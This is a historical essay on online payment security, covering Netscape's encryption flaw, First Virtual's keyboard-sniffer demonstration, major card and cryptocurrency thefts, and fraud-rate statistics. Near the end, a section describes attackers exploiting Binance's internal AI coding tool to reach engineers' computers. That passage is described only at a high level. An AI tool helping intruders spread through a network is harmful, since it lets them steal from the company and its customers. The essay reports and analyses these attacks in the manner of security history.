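Their attack also worked on the 128-bit version, which until then had been the answer to Doligez's attack. It also removed the defence that an attack would be too expensive, since 25 seconds of computing costs almost nothing. People still using the faulty browser were protected because few criminals could capture the traffic or knew about the flaw. Years later, Anderson still knew of no confirmed theft by eavesdropping, which is further evidence that thieves were not looking for card numbers on the network.

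Netscape quickly released a version that drew on more sources of randomness. In *Random seed*, its chief cryptographer, Taher ElGamal (1995), asked outside experts to help get the fix right, and the company published the source code of the patch. Bidzos said that Netscape had declined his offer to review the browser's security before its first release. Jeff Weinstein, who had since taken over Netscape's security library, admitted that he had not thought to examine the seed code. According to Gutmann, servers that ran the fixed version for long periods could run out of file handles, and some of the steps that gathered random data then failed without warning.

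On 9 October another Berkeley student, Paul Gauthier (1995), complained in *Basic Flaws in Internet Security and Commerce* that attention to protocols and randomness had obscured more fundamental flaws. For a transaction to be safe, users also had to be able to trust the computers at both ends. An attacker could, for instance, alter a program while someone was downloading it. Two days later Markoff (1995) wrote on the front page of the New York Times, in *Discovery of Internet Flaws Is Setback for On-Line Trade*, that the Internet might need a time-consuming redesign before it was safe for business, though online trade went ahead without one.

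### The program that watched the keyboard

First Virtual Holdings had run a payment system since October 1994 that did not rely on encryption. *Perils and Pitfalls of Practical CyberCommerce* (Borenstein, 1996) describes how it worked. A buyer gave the company a card number once, by telephone, and received a "Virtual PIN" to use online. Whenever somebody used that PIN, First Virtual e-mailed the buyer, who could answer "yes", "no" or "fraud". The company charged the card only if the buyer answered "yes".

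In late January 1996 First Virtual announced that it had written a program to steal card numbers before they were encrypted. Garfinkel (1996) reported in *Program shows ease of stealing credit information* that the program posed as a screen saver and monitored the keyboard. When someone typed a card number, it played sinister music and displayed the number with an icon for the type of card. First Virtual had shown the program to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the White House.

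Card numbers are easy to spot in a stream of typing because the last digit checks the others. Only one random string of digits in ten passes this check, and length and opening digits rule out most of those that do. Nathaniel Borenstein, First Virtual's chief scientist, said that recognizing card numbers took about eight lines of code. One programmer had produced the first working version in about a week.

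In First Virtual's *FV Demonstrates Fatal Flaw in Software Encryption of Credit Cards*, Borenstein wrote that software encryption of card numbers "can NEVER be made safe" and told consumers, "NEVER TYPE YOUR CREDIT CARD NUMBER INTO A COMPUTER." A day later, in *Apology and clarification* (1996), he restated his case for the cypherpunks as a claim "to be proven or disproven". He claimed that one good programmer could, in less than a month, write a program that spread by itself, collected unlimited card numbers and sent them back untraceably. He later warned that such a theft could bring down the card system.

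The claim had four parts: home computers were easy to infect, keyboard monitors were easy to write, software could easily recognize card numbers, and a thief could send them over the Internet without a trace. First Virtual's program demonstrated only the keyboard monitoring and the recognition of card numbers. Somebody had to install it by hand, and as a precaution it never transmitted anything. Borenstein said he knew good methods for sending the numbers untraceably but would not publish them. Olin Sibert, a security specialist, wrote in RISKS Digest (1996) that the dispute depended on things nobody could measure, such as the competence of attackers and the difficulty of turning a prototype into a secret, error-free product on a mass scale. Depending on the assumptions, he wrote, society could collapse in a fortnight or nothing much would happen.

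### The replies

Many readers objected that the technique was old. Jonathan Rochkind wrote that everyone had known about key capture forever, and a representative of the American Bankers Association called it "a classic attack". In *I gave FV the idea for the keyboard sniffer*, Bryce (1996) pointed out that he had described a similar attack on digital cash only weeks earlier. He still thought the threat was real and praised Borenstein for thinking about ordinary users. Borenstein replied that only the combination was new, because it allowed automated theft on a large scale.

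Rochkind also called the announcement an advertisement in the form of a security alert. First Virtual had an obvious interest, which it acknowledged. Cipher's *Credit Cards on the Net* (1996) suggested that the company might have timed its announcement in anticipation of SET, which Visa and MasterCard announced on 1 February. First Virtual's interest and timing are good reasons to distrust its choice of remedy, but they don't affect whether a program can read keystrokes.

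A more damaging objection was that the same attack worked on First Virtual. Weinstein explained that a thief could tamper with the part of Windows that handled Internet traffic. The altered software could pick up the Virtual PIN, which travelled unencrypted, hide the confirmation e-mail from the buyer and answer "yes". Roy Silvernail argued similarly that Borenstein had not followed his own assumptions through, since a hostile program that could read the keyboard could also interfere with the mail.

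Borenstein conceded that First Virtual's own system could be attacked, although the announcement had claimed it was immune. When Eric Hughes, a fellow cypherpunk, asked for someone to write a program that hid selected confirmation messages, Borenstein answered that he had already written one. He said that forging single payments was easy in almost any system and that his concern was the theft of millions of card numbers. He told another critic that a forged "yes" would appear on the next card bill and lead investigators to the infected computer, whereas a stolen card number gave no clue to where the theft had happened. This difference made First Virtual's system harder to rob on a large scale.

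Weinstein thought First Virtual's real protection was that it sold only information, which thieves did not much want. Borenstein's June article partly supports this, saying that the company began with information products partly because a seller of physical goods loses more when a payment goes wrong. First Virtual's low fraud rate is therefore weak evidence that e-mail confirmation prevented fraud.

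### How far the warning was right

Borenstein was right that encryption starts only after a card number has passed from the keyboard through the operating system, and that no browser could guarantee that the rest of the machine was free of malicious software. His critics accepted this, and their own attacks on First Virtual relied on the same weakness, which he called "the permanent insecurity of the consumer platform" in February. Criminals later used programs that intercepted keystrokes, notably against bank customers.

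The advice was much weaker. American cardholders had little to lose, so it mainly protected merchants and banks. It also did not protect card numbers stored on a merchant's server, which a thief could steal however the customer had placed the order. Few people followed the advice. First Virtual had registered 240,000 buyers worldwide by September 1997 (Huff and Wade, 1999, *First Virtual Holdings Incorporated*), while millions of Americans paid by card online that year.

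Whether Borenstein's forecast was right depends on what "safe" means. He was right that encryption could not keep a card number secret if it was typed into an infected computer. He was too pessimistic if "safe" means that shops could trade this way and survive the losses, as people went on typing in their card numbers and online sales kept growing. The forecast is also hard to check, because he expected the first sign of a mass theft to be a gradual rise in card fraud with nothing to link it to the Internet, and that could have had many other causes.

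### Why the general flaw remained

Netscape's random-number flaw was in a small piece of the company's own code, so Netscape could rewrite it and shoppers only had to install the new version. Legal restrictions made the 40-bit key harder to replace, but people already knew that the solution was a longer key.

First Virtual reported its program to Netscape under the browser maker's "bugs bounty" scheme, but Netscape had no bug to fix because the program used documented Windows functions that screen savers and keyboard macros also needed. Antivirus software could recognise one version, but a criminal could then change the program. When someone suggested letting shoppers click on pictures of digits instead of typing, Borenstein replied that a thief could adapt to any fixed method. An irregular one might work, but he had used a site with a similar approach and found it "very painful".

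The other remedies required even more effort from people. Every household would have needed new equipment to use smart cards and home card readers. First Virtual's own system required buyers to sign up in advance and then find a shop that accepted it. An analyst at Gartner told American Banker that this "requires premeditation", when many people wanted their purchases right away. Shoppers would have had to take the extra trouble to prevent losses that fell mostly on merchants, and a merchant who insisted on it risked losing the sale to a competitor who did not.

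## Major thefts and what they show

While researchers were demonstrating attacks, criminals were already stealing money and card numbers, mostly by simpler means. Court records, company filings and press reports document the best-known cases from the break-in to the final cost.

### Citibank, 1994

In July 1994 several corporate customers of Citibank noticed that a total of $400,000 was missing from their accounts, according to the FBI's *A Byte Out of History* (2014). Vladimir Levin, a programmer in St Petersburg, and his accomplices had stolen it. American Banker's *In Brief* reported that they used customers' passwords and codes to send the money to accounts they controlled in five countries, including Finland, Israel and the United States. They made about 40 transfers, totalling more than $10 million.

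The ring got in through a dial-up wire transfer service, according to an FBI summary quoted by CTOvision, a technology website. The theft therefore did not involve the web, and encryption would not have stopped someone who had a valid password. In the version told on Darknet Diaries, a podcast about computer crime, another hacker, Buckazoid, found the system first and worked out the commands for moving money. He noticed that the machine logged every command and transfer, decided not to risk it, and told Levin.

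His caution was sensible. Harmon (1995) reported in *Hacking Theft of $10 Million From Citibank Revealed* that Citibank recovered all but $400,000. By August 1995, police had arrested six suspects. The unrecovered sum matches the amount missing when customers first complained, which suggests that nearly all the lasting loss came before the bank started watching. Levin was sentenced to three years in prison and ordered to pay Citibank about $240,000, so the bank itself had borne the loss. Levin's ring had in effect sent the payments to themselves, as McChesney thought only foolish thieves would, and the trail led to them.

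### Five thefts of card numbers

A thief who steals a card number only copies it, so police cannot recover it the way they can sometimes recover stolen money. The bank has to cancel the number and issue a new card.

| Theft | Card numbers taken | Way in | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netcom, by early 1995 | About 20,000 | Unclear | No known fraudulent charges |
| CD Universe, 1999–2000 | 300,000 by the thief's count; about 25,000 published | The online shop's server | Card issuers, for new cards |
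| TJX, 2005–2006 | 45.7 million by the company's count; 94 million by the banks' | A shop's wireless network | TJX, including up to $65 million to card-issuing banks |
| Heartland, 2007–2009 | About 130 million | A form on the company's website | Heartland, roughly $140 million before insurance |
| Target, 2013 | 40 million | A contractor's password | Target, $292 million, of which insurers covered $90 million |

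When the FBI arrested the fugitive hacker Kevin Mitnick in February 1995, he had a copy of a customer file containing credit card numbers from Netcom, a large Internet provider. Netcom had kept the numbers on a computer that outsiders could reach. Hackers had reportedly been passing the file around for months, so Mitnick may not have taken it himself. No evidence emerged that he had charged anything to the cards. The arrest came nine months before Hallam-Baker's warning about merchants' servers.

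The CD Universe theft came closest to what online shoppers feared. An intruder demanded $100,000 from the online music shop to keep quiet about the card numbers he had copied. When the shop refused, he began giving the numbers away on a website. He said a flaw in the shop's card-processing software had made the theft possible, but its maker disputed this. American Express and Discover replaced customers' cards. As far as is publicly known, nobody prosecuted the thief.

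In July 2005 a group that included Albert Gonzalez, a hacker from Miami, broke the outdated encryption on a Marshalls store's wireless network. From there they got into the central computers of TJX, which owns the discount chains Marshalls and T.J. Maxx, and copied old transaction records. According to TJX's annual report, the records covered 45.7 million cards, about three-quarters of which had expired or lacked full data from the magnetic stripe. The group later also captured data from new payments, which TJX sent unencrypted for approval.

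Heartland Payment Systems passed card payments from shops and restaurants to the card networks. Gonzalez and others typed database commands into a form on its website, and a programming error caused the company's computers to run them. Some months later the group reached the payment system and installed a program that copied card data as it passed through.

At Target the thieves used a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, according to a 2014 report by the staff of the US Senate's commerce committee. They put malicious software on the tills to read each card's data from memory just after the customer swiped it.

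The three largest thefts had little to do with online shopping. Most of the victims had paid in person, so people who avoided using their cards online out of caution could still have had their card details stolen at Target.

### Stored data and data in transit

Specialists had argued since 1995 that thieves would steal stored card numbers rather than intercept them in transit. Netcom, CD Universe and the first stage of the TJX theft fit this prediction, but Heartland does not, because the thieves there copied data in transit. They took more cards than were taken in the other four cases combined, if TJX's own count is used for its theft. Target is hard to classify because the software captured data during payment, when it was neither stored nor being transmitted. Measured by the number of cards, most of the data in these five cases was therefore stolen while companies were processing live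 payments.

A narrower version of the claim holds up. No one is known, in any of the five cases, to have read card numbers as they crossed the public Internet from shopper to shop, the stretch that worried the public. The thieves broke into a company's own systems and took the card data they could reach there. They had good reason to prefer live payments, because the card networks had banned shops from keeping full magnetic-stripe data and most of TJX's old records were of little use.

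The TJX theft also complicates the idea that criminals had no interest in eavesdropping. The thieves broke the weak encryption on one shop's wireless network, which was worth the effort because it led to tens of millions of cards rather than just one.

### The forecast that mass theft would destroy the card system

In June 1996 Borenstein and his colleagues at First Virtual imagined a criminal who had found a flaw in the encryption and could read a practically endless stream of card numbers. They wrote that banks often traced card fraud by its pattern of use, so a smart thief with millions of numbers would use each one only once. A criminal who was more of a vandal than a thief could defraud a significant percentage of the world's cards in a single day, "essentially destroying the integrity of the whole credit card system". They also mentioned ordinary break-ins at a merchant, processor or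 bank connected to the Internet, which is much closer to how the big thefts happened.

The forecast's first claim, that the card system was unlikely to prosper if a single criminal could steal so many numbers, was wrong. Gonzalez took part in both the TJX and Heartland thefts, and people kept paying by card. Its second claim, about a day of mass vandalism, has never been properly tested because nobody is known to have tried it. The card system's survival is good evidence about thieves who want money, but weaker evidence about someone who only wants to cause damage.

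The thieves' main difficulty was turning card numbers into money. At one purchase per second, it would take 463 days to use each of the 40 million cards stolen from Target once. Each purchase also needs a delivery address or someone at a till, and then a buyer for the goods. Thieves therefore sold card numbers in batches to other criminals, who had the same problem on a smaller scale. One group in Florida used data stolen from TJX to buy gift cards, then used those to buy about $8 million worth of goods.

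The security journalist Brian Krebs estimated in 2014 that criminals had sold and used between 1 million and 3 million of the Target cards, or 2.5% to 7.5% of the total, before banks cancelled the rest. In the TJX litigation, a Visa official put fraud losses at $68 million to $83 million on about 65 million Visa accounts, or little more than $1 per stolen number. Both estimates are rough because nobody can be sure which theft a fraudulent charge came from, but they are far too low to amount to a collapse.

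The fastest thefts worked in the opposite way from the one Borenstein described. In February 2013, according to US prosecutors, gangs in 24 countries made about 36,000 cash machine withdrawals in roughly ten hours and took $40 million. They used copies of about a dozen prepaid cards whose limits hackers had removed. The gangs had enough card numbers but needed people to collect the cash.

Borenstein's reasoning about detection also overlooked that banks can look for a pattern across many cards as well as on one. Suppose 1% of a bank's cards were used at a certain chain in a given month. Of 1,000 cards with fraudulent charges, about ten would have been used there by chance. If 400 were, the bank has probably found the source of the leak. This works even if the thief uses each card only once, because the bank needs just one reported charge per card, and spreading the fraud over more cards gives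 the bank more evidence.

Banks did find thefts this way. Visa and MasterCard alerted Heartland to suspicious charges in the autumn of 2008, before the company found the program on its network. Krebs reported that in December 2013 a small New England bank bought about 20 of its own customers' cards from an online black market and found that all had been used at Target in the same few weeks. The method is slow, though. Heartland's thieves had months to work, and a one-day attack would be over before many customers saw their bills.

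A bank that knows which cards are affected can make the stolen numbers worthless by replacing the cards. After the Target theft, American banks and credit unions spent about $200 million reissuing 21.8 million cards, according to trade association figures that Krebs collected. That is about $9 per card, more than the average fraud loss per stolen number in Visa's TJX estimate. Replacing every card can therefore cost more than the fraud it prevents, and some banks watched the accounts instead.

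Card payments can also be reversed. Chargebacks and the legal limits on customers' liability gave people little reason to stop using their cards after a theft. Even the damage done by Borenstein's vandal would have been mostly charges that banks could cancel. He might have forced banks to suspend card payments for days, which would have been a serious disruption but probably wouldn't have ended the card system.

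### When payments could not be reversed

Thieves did much better when they moved money directly, in ways the victim could not easily reverse. Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, kept dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to a 2018 US criminal complaint against a North Korean programmer, hackers posing as a job applicant e-mailed the bank's staff a link to a malicious file. Then, in February 2016, they used the bank's connection to SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions, to order 35 transfers worth nearly $1 billion.

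The New York Fed made five of these transfers, totaling $101 million, and stopped the rest. A transfer of $20 million to Sri Lanka came back after another bank queried a misspelled name. The other $81 million reached accounts in Manila, and much of it disappeared into casinos. The thieves had chosen dates that delayed contact between the banks. The Bangladeshi weekend begins on Friday, New York was closed on Saturday and Sunday, and Monday was a holiday in the Philippines. By the time the banks could talk, most of the money was gone. The Philippines returned about $15 million that year, so Bangladesh had recovered roughly a third of the money, compared with about 96% in the Citibank case.

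On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. The FBI had also blamed the group for the largest earlier theft, from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The attackers took $1.46 billion from Bybit after compromising a software developer's laptop at an outside supplier, according to Gerut (2026).

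Nobody runs Bitcoin the way Visa runs its network, so no company could reverse the transfers. However, some of the stolen funds were in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar that their issuers can freeze. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, reported that the issuers Tether and Circle and the exchange Coinbase had frozen about $2.5 billion in stablecoins, and considered the rest gone for good. Because the same thieves took both kinds of currency on the same day, the difference between them is probably the best evidence here that control over payments after a theft matters.

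The rest moved quickly. The analysis firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Some trading platforms argued that they were decentralised and could not block anyone. Michael Barnhart, who researches North Korean hacking at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor usually hands stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers, who then bear the risk that the funds will be frozen.

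Estimates of the frozen amount range from $2.5 billion to about $3 billion. The Justice Department put it at over $2.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion* (2026). A freeze only stops the thieves from spending the money. Binance still has to get it back, and the government may first have to go to court. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a forfeiture action for more than $1.1 billion on 23 November. By 2 December Binance had recovered $28 million, less than half a percent of the total. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) called this the first major recovery.

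Binance promised to reimburse its customers in full, so it bears the net loss, which Roberts put at roughly $3.8 billion. *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company had enough of the stolen currencies in reserve to cover 90% of the missing assets. The exchange survived because it could afford to repay customers even though nobody could reverse the theft. A smaller exchange might have failed, and its customers would then have lost their money.

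### What the hijacked AI tool added

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the account of the break-in that Binance published on 3 November. In June an employee on the team that develops the exchange's wallets wanted to install an AI coding tool. He clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a doctored copy of Homebrew, a program that engineers use to install other software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets.

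A hacker posing as a project director then approached a second engineer through a genuine job site. After interviews with a fake company, the engineer received a test assignment in September containing code that gave the hackers control of his computer. In October they used that computer to exploit one of Binance's internal AI tools, which helped them reach two more engineers' computers. They drained the wallets from a third engineer's computer.

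Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, told Yahoo Finance that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagreed about this case, arguing in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the victim's own AI tool was new. He said the fake recruiter, malicious file, reused passwords and overly broad permission were all familiar, and "none of it required a model".

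The public evidence favours Segal. Roberts found no sign that AI agents had carried out the attack, though he thought its speed suggested that the hackers used AI to improve their methods. Tom Robinson of Elliptic thought the laundering was ordinary automation under human supervision. Zhao had an interest in describing the attack as hard to resist. Segal sells a system that looks for suspicious activity on video calls, so he would gain little by playing down what attackers can do with AI.

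It is still unclear how much the internal tool mattered, because the hackers might have reached those two computers without it. They already controlled one engineer's machine, and intruders at TJX and Target had moved from computer to computer without such a tool. But the hackers destroyed many of their traces. Binance first blamed a single laptop and later found other points of entry, so its account may change again.

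### Thefts that stayed out of the record

These cases became famous because they were large or unusual, or because somebody made them public. *Russian Computer Hackers Caught with More Than $10 Million*, a university lecture slide based on newspaper reports, notes that the Citibank theft came out only because the United States was trying to extradite Levin. CD Universe might have kept its theft quiet if the extortionist had not published the numbers. Banks and shops that discovered thefts in the 1990s often had good reasons to say nothing. California began requiring companies to tell customers about stolen data in 2003, and other states followed, so some of the apparent increase in card thefts during the 2000s must be due to greater disclosure.

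Case reports also leave out the companies that had no thefts. Five large card thefts in two decades would be alarming if only 50 companies had held card data, but much less so if millions had. The cases can show which routes thieves used, but not how common such thefts are.

Small thefts are missing as well. According to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, a security company's study of North Korean hacking, mainstream reporting leaves out hundreds of smaller cryptocurrency thefts from individuals and young companies. It cites an independent researcher, Taylor Monahan, who attributed to North Korea 263 thefts worth $6.75 billion between 2016 and early 2026. The Binance theft alone nearly doubled that total. An average taken from such a list depends mostly on whether the period includes the largest theft, and would have been very different in September 2026 than two months later.

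## Recorded losses from online card fraud

The famous thefts show how criminals got card numbers. The fraud rate, which is the share of spending lost to fraud, is a better guide to how much they took from ordinary online trade, because it includes the many small fraudulent payments that newspapers didn't report.

Merchants, banks and regulators have all published loss rates for online card fraud, and these can differ by a factor of ten or more. Much of the difference arises because they count different losses and divide them by different totals. A merchant may count every order it was never paid for, including those that customers falsely deny placing, while a bank counts the payments it has recorded as fraudulent. Some divide the losses by online sales and others by all card spending, most of which still takes place in shops.

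### What North American merchants reported

The best-known figures on fraud in online sales come from CyberSource, a payment company that sells fraud screening and later became part of Visa. In its annual surveys, North American merchants reported losing 3.6% of their online revenue to fraud in 2000, 1.8% in 2004, 1.4% in 2008 and 0.9% in 2012. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2013), 1.8% was the highest rate in the ten years to 2012, so the rate had already halved by 2003.

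Total losses went the other way for most of the decade. Dividing each year's losses by its rate gives the sales that CyberSource's figures imply:

| Year | Share of online revenue lost | Total losses | Implied online sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.6% | $1.5 billion | $42 billion |
| 2008 | 1.4% | $4.0 billion | $286 billion |
| 2010 | 0.9% | $2.7 billion | $300 billion |
| 2011 | 1.0% | $3.4 billion | $340 billion |
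| 2012 | 0.9% | $3.5 billion | $389 billion |

Between 2000 and 2008, implied sales grew almost sevenfold while the share lost to fraud fell by about three-fifths, so losses rose to 2.7 times their 2000 level. If that share had stayed at 3.6%, merchants would have lost about $10.3 billion in 2008 instead of $4.0 billion.

The implied sales are only a rough check. For 2000 they are well above the roughly $30 billion a year that the Census Bureau's figures suggest, although the Census Bureau leaves out travel bookings and CyberSource's survey also covered Canada. If CyberSource calculated its totals by multiplying the surveyed rate by another source's sales estimate, as survey firms often do, dividing the totals by the rate just gives that estimate back.

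The share of revenue lost can also rise while the share of fraudulent orders falls. PaymentsJournal's *CyberSource 2012 Fraud Survey* (2012) reports that 0.6% of orders were fraudulent in 2011, down from 0.9% and the lowest in the survey's 13 years. But the share of revenue lost rose because thieves placed larger orders. Their average order was $250, compared with $150 for a genuine one, and at those averages 0.6% of orders make up about 1.0% of order value.

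CyberSource had an interest in making fraud look serious, but that does not explain why its own figure fell by three-quarters in twelve years. Its sampling is a bigger worry. The early samples were small, and even the 2013 report relied on only 312 companies. Merchants that closed partly because of fraud could not answer the next survey, which would have lowered the reported average. The rate also leaves out sales lost when merchants turned away honest customers. In 2012 merchants rejected 2.9% of domestic orders and 7.5% of international ones on suspicion of fraud, and nobody knows how many of those orders were genuine.

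### Why the newest survey does not continue the series

The survey still appears every year, and Visa's *2024 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2024) is billed as the 25th edition. In Cybersource's *2023 Global Ecommerce Payments And Fraud Report* (2023), merchants around the world put their losses at 2.9% of online revenue, down from 3.6% a year earlier. The latest figure, in the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), is 3.5%. If these figures continued the older series, the fraud rate would have roughly quadrupled since 2012 and returned to its 2000 level.

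The survey question has hardly changed. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), its own version of the same study, quotes it as asking for "the percentage of your annual eCommerce revenue lost due to payment fraud globally". The sample has changed a great deal and now consists of 1,278 payment and fraud professionals in 37 countries. For 2026 the researchers deliberately included more merchants from Europe and Latin America. The European average then rose from 2.8% to 4.1% in one year.

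Geography and company size do not explain the high figures, because North American merchants reported 3.1% and companies with more than $50 million in online revenue reported 3.2%. The widest gap is between members of the Merchant Risk Council, a trade association for fraud and payment specialists, and other large companies. Members reported losing 0.6%, while the other large companies reported 3.9%. Members may well be better at stopping fraud, but they may also be better at measuring it, since more of their answers came from risk and compliance staff, while more of the other companies' answers came from senior managers and IT staff. The 0.6% is also approximate because the survey included only 69 members.

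Other answers suggest that many respondents were guessing. In the 2023 edition, merchants estimated that they spent about a tenth of their online revenue on managing payment fraud. That would be more than three times what they said they lost to the fraud itself, and more than many retailers' profit margins.

Ravelin, another company that sells fraud detection, surveyed 1,504 professionals in ten countries, and its results also suggest that the 3.5% average is too high. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Ravelin Report Finds Hope, Challenge in Merchant Fraud Fight*, 42% of companies lost more than 1.1% of their revenue and 5% lost more than 4%. If 58% of companies lost 1.1% and another 37% lost 4%, the most their brackets allow, they would contribute 2.1 percentage points to the average. The remaining 5% would have to lose 28% of their revenue to bring the average up to 3.5%, which is hard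 to believe. However, Ravelin may have asked about all revenue and not just online sales, which would make its percentages lower.

The recent surveys are therefore weak evidence that online fraud has returned to its 2000 level. They are also the only current figures here for North America or the world, so the American record is much less certain after 2012.

### Fraud on British cards

Card issuers record individual frauds, so they do not have to rely on a manager's estimate. In Britain, their trade association, UK Finance, collects these records. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* puts fraud at 0.057% of all card spending in 2025, down from 0.084% in 2016. This rate covers all British cards, in shops and at cash machines as well as online, so it is not directly comparable with the merchants' percentages.

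| | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud per £100 of card spending | 8.4p | 5.7p | −32% |
| All card fraud losses | £618.1 million | £594.9 million | −4% |
| All card fraud cases | 1.82 million | 3.78 million | +107% |
| Remote purchase losses | £432.3 million | £423.5 million | −2% |
| Remote purchase cases | 1.44 million | 3.20 million | +122% |
| Average loss per remote purchase case | £300 | £132 | −56% |

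Remote purchase fraud, the British name for card-not-present fraud, made up 71% of card fraud losses in 2025. Losses from it peaked at £506.4 million in 2018, fell to £360.5 million by 2023, and then rose again. UK Finance attributes £250.8 million of the 2025 losses to online shopping in the UK, the most since 2018.

UK Finance counts cases by card, so someone who loses money on two cards appears as two cases. It counts only successful frauds, and it includes money that the banks later recovered. It misses false charges that cardholders never notice. UK Finance represents the banks and is campaigning for technology and telephone companies to pay more towards the cost of fraud, which gives it a reason to stress how much fraud there is. A falling fraud rate does not help that campaign, so there is little reason to suspect that the banks invented the fall.

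UK Finance's rate for 2018 is probably wrong. At 0.070%, it is well below the rates for 2017 and 2019, although losses in 2018 were the highest in the series. Dividing losses by the rate implies that British card spending was £681 billion in 2017, £959 billion in 2018 and £740 billion in 2019, but spending almost certainly did not jump by 40% and then drop back. Without the 2018 figure, the rate falls fairly steadily from 2019 to 2023 and then levels off.

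UK Finance does not publish a separate fraud rate for remote purchases, but it can be roughly estimated from the 2025 figures, which imply total card spending of about £1.04 trillion. If a third of that spending was remote, fraud losses were about 0.12% of remote spending. If half was remote, they were about 0.08%.

A risk can look much smaller when losses are compared with too broad a sales figure. In an early article meant to calm online shoppers, The Independent compared £8.2 million of fraud in which nobody had stolen or copied the card itself with £100 billion of credit card spending. It calculated a share of less than 0.01% and called this kind of crime "virtually non existent". But people then made most of their card payments in person, so the percentage is a poor measure of the risk of a remote purchase. The same calculation with UK Finance's figures for 2025 gives about 0.04%, roughly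 five times as much, although these figures also include debit cards. The amount stolen has grown about fiftyfold, before adjusting for inflation.

The average loss has fallen partly because criminals have changed their methods. UK Finance reports that they increasingly trick customers into revealing the one-time passcodes their banks send, then use a code to make a single purchase or to add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone. In another scheme, a fake seller on social media offers a bargain, orders the item from a real shop with somebody else's card, and keeps the buyer's money. The buyer receives the goods and may never learn of the crime. UK Finance also thinks that the extra checks have reduced the average loss, even though criminals often get around them.

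### Remote payments and payments at a till

European regulators publish the separate rates that the British figures lack. Under EU law, banks and other payment companies must report fraud twice a year, and the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank combine the data. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts fraud on cards issued in the European Economic Area at €1.3 billion in 2024, or 0.033% of the value of all card payments. That was less than a third of all reported payment fraud, most of which involved bank transfers.

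| Card payments in 2024 | Remote | Not remote |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending | about 28% | about 72% |
| Share of fraud by value | about 83% | about 17% |
| Fraud rate by value | 0.091% | 0.007% |
| Fraud rate by number of payments | 0.068% | 0.003% |

A euro spent remotely was thus 13 times as likely to go to a thief as a euro spent in person. People who thought in the 1990s that paying online was riskier than paying in a shop were right, at least about fraudulent payments. The rates do not show where thieves got the card numbers, which may have been offline.

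Fraud rates on card payments were about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the EEA than for domestic payments. European rules on strong customer authentication, which require two proofs of identity, may not apply to payments involving a party outside the EEA.

The EBA and ECB warn that some companies submitted incomplete data or put payments in the wrong category, and that three years are too few to establish a trend. An older series, in the ECB's *Seventh report on card fraud*, shows the rate falling from 0.048% in 2009 to 0.036% in 2019, with a low of 0.035% in 2017. Card networks supplied those figures, which also covered Britain, so the difference between 0.036% in 2019 and 0.033% in 2024 may not be a real decline. In the older series, thefts became smaller and more frequent, as they did in Britain. The average fraudulent payment fell by about 41% between 2015 and 2019,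 to €77. In 2019, the number of fraudulent payments rose by 14.8% and their total value by 3.4%.

The European records also provide a check on the merchant surveys. European merchants estimated in the 2026 survey that they lost 4.1% of their online revenue, which is 45 times the rate that European banks and payment companies recorded for remote card payments. Some of the gap must come from differences in coverage, since merchants also accept other forms of payment, sell to customers on other continents, and lose money to buyers who abuse refunds. But these differences can hardly explain a 45-fold gap. The regulators' figure is more trustworthy because it comes from records of individual payments.

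### Scoring the two forecasts

In 1995 Forrester predicted that companies would lose $1 to fraud for every $1,000 of Internet transactions. CyberSource's figure for 2000 was $36, but the two may not be comparable, because it is unclear whose losses Forrester was predicting. The original article, which Light Ray (1995) forwarded to the cypherpunks list in *your financial transactions posting*, refers to what "companies" would lose. This suggests a measure of merchants' losses, but the MasterCard figure the article uses for comparison is a card network's measure.

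The closest later figure from a card network was Visa's, which put online fraud at 25 to 28 cents per $100, or $2.50 to $2.80 per $1,000. The research firm Jupiter used it in a 2001 report, summarised in E-Commerce Times' *E-Shopper Fears of Online Fraud Are Distorted*. Gartner, another research firm, estimated that American merchants lost more than $700 million to online fraud in 2001, which InternetNews' *Fraud Continues to Haunt Online Retail* (2002) gives as 1.14% of online sales.

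| Source of estimate | Year | Fraud per $1,000 of online sales |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | 2001 | $2.50 to $2.80 |
| Gartner | 2001 | $11.40 |
| Celent | 2000 | $30 |
| CyberSource | 2000 | $36 |

Visa and CyberSource could both have been right. Suppose nine small shops each sell $1 million worth of goods online and lose 4% of it to fraud, while one large shop sells $991 million and loses 0.2%. A survey that gives every shop equal weight will report an average loss of 3.6%. A card network that adds up all the payments will find $2.3 million of fraud on $1 billion of sales, or 0.23%. Merchants may also include losses in their fraud figures that never reach the card network, such as refunds they give directly to angry customers.

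Forrester's forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about 2.5 on the most favourable measure and 36 on the least. Its claim, meant to reassure people, that online payments would be safer than card payments in general was even less accurate. At Visa, the online fraud rate was about four times the overall rate of 70 cents per $1,000. The European rate for remote payments in 2024, 91 cents per €1,000, was close to the $1 per $1,000 that Forrester forecast. This is weak support for the forecast, which gave no date, because the figure came 29 years later and from a different continent. In-person payments had also become much safer by then, so remote payments were still riskier.

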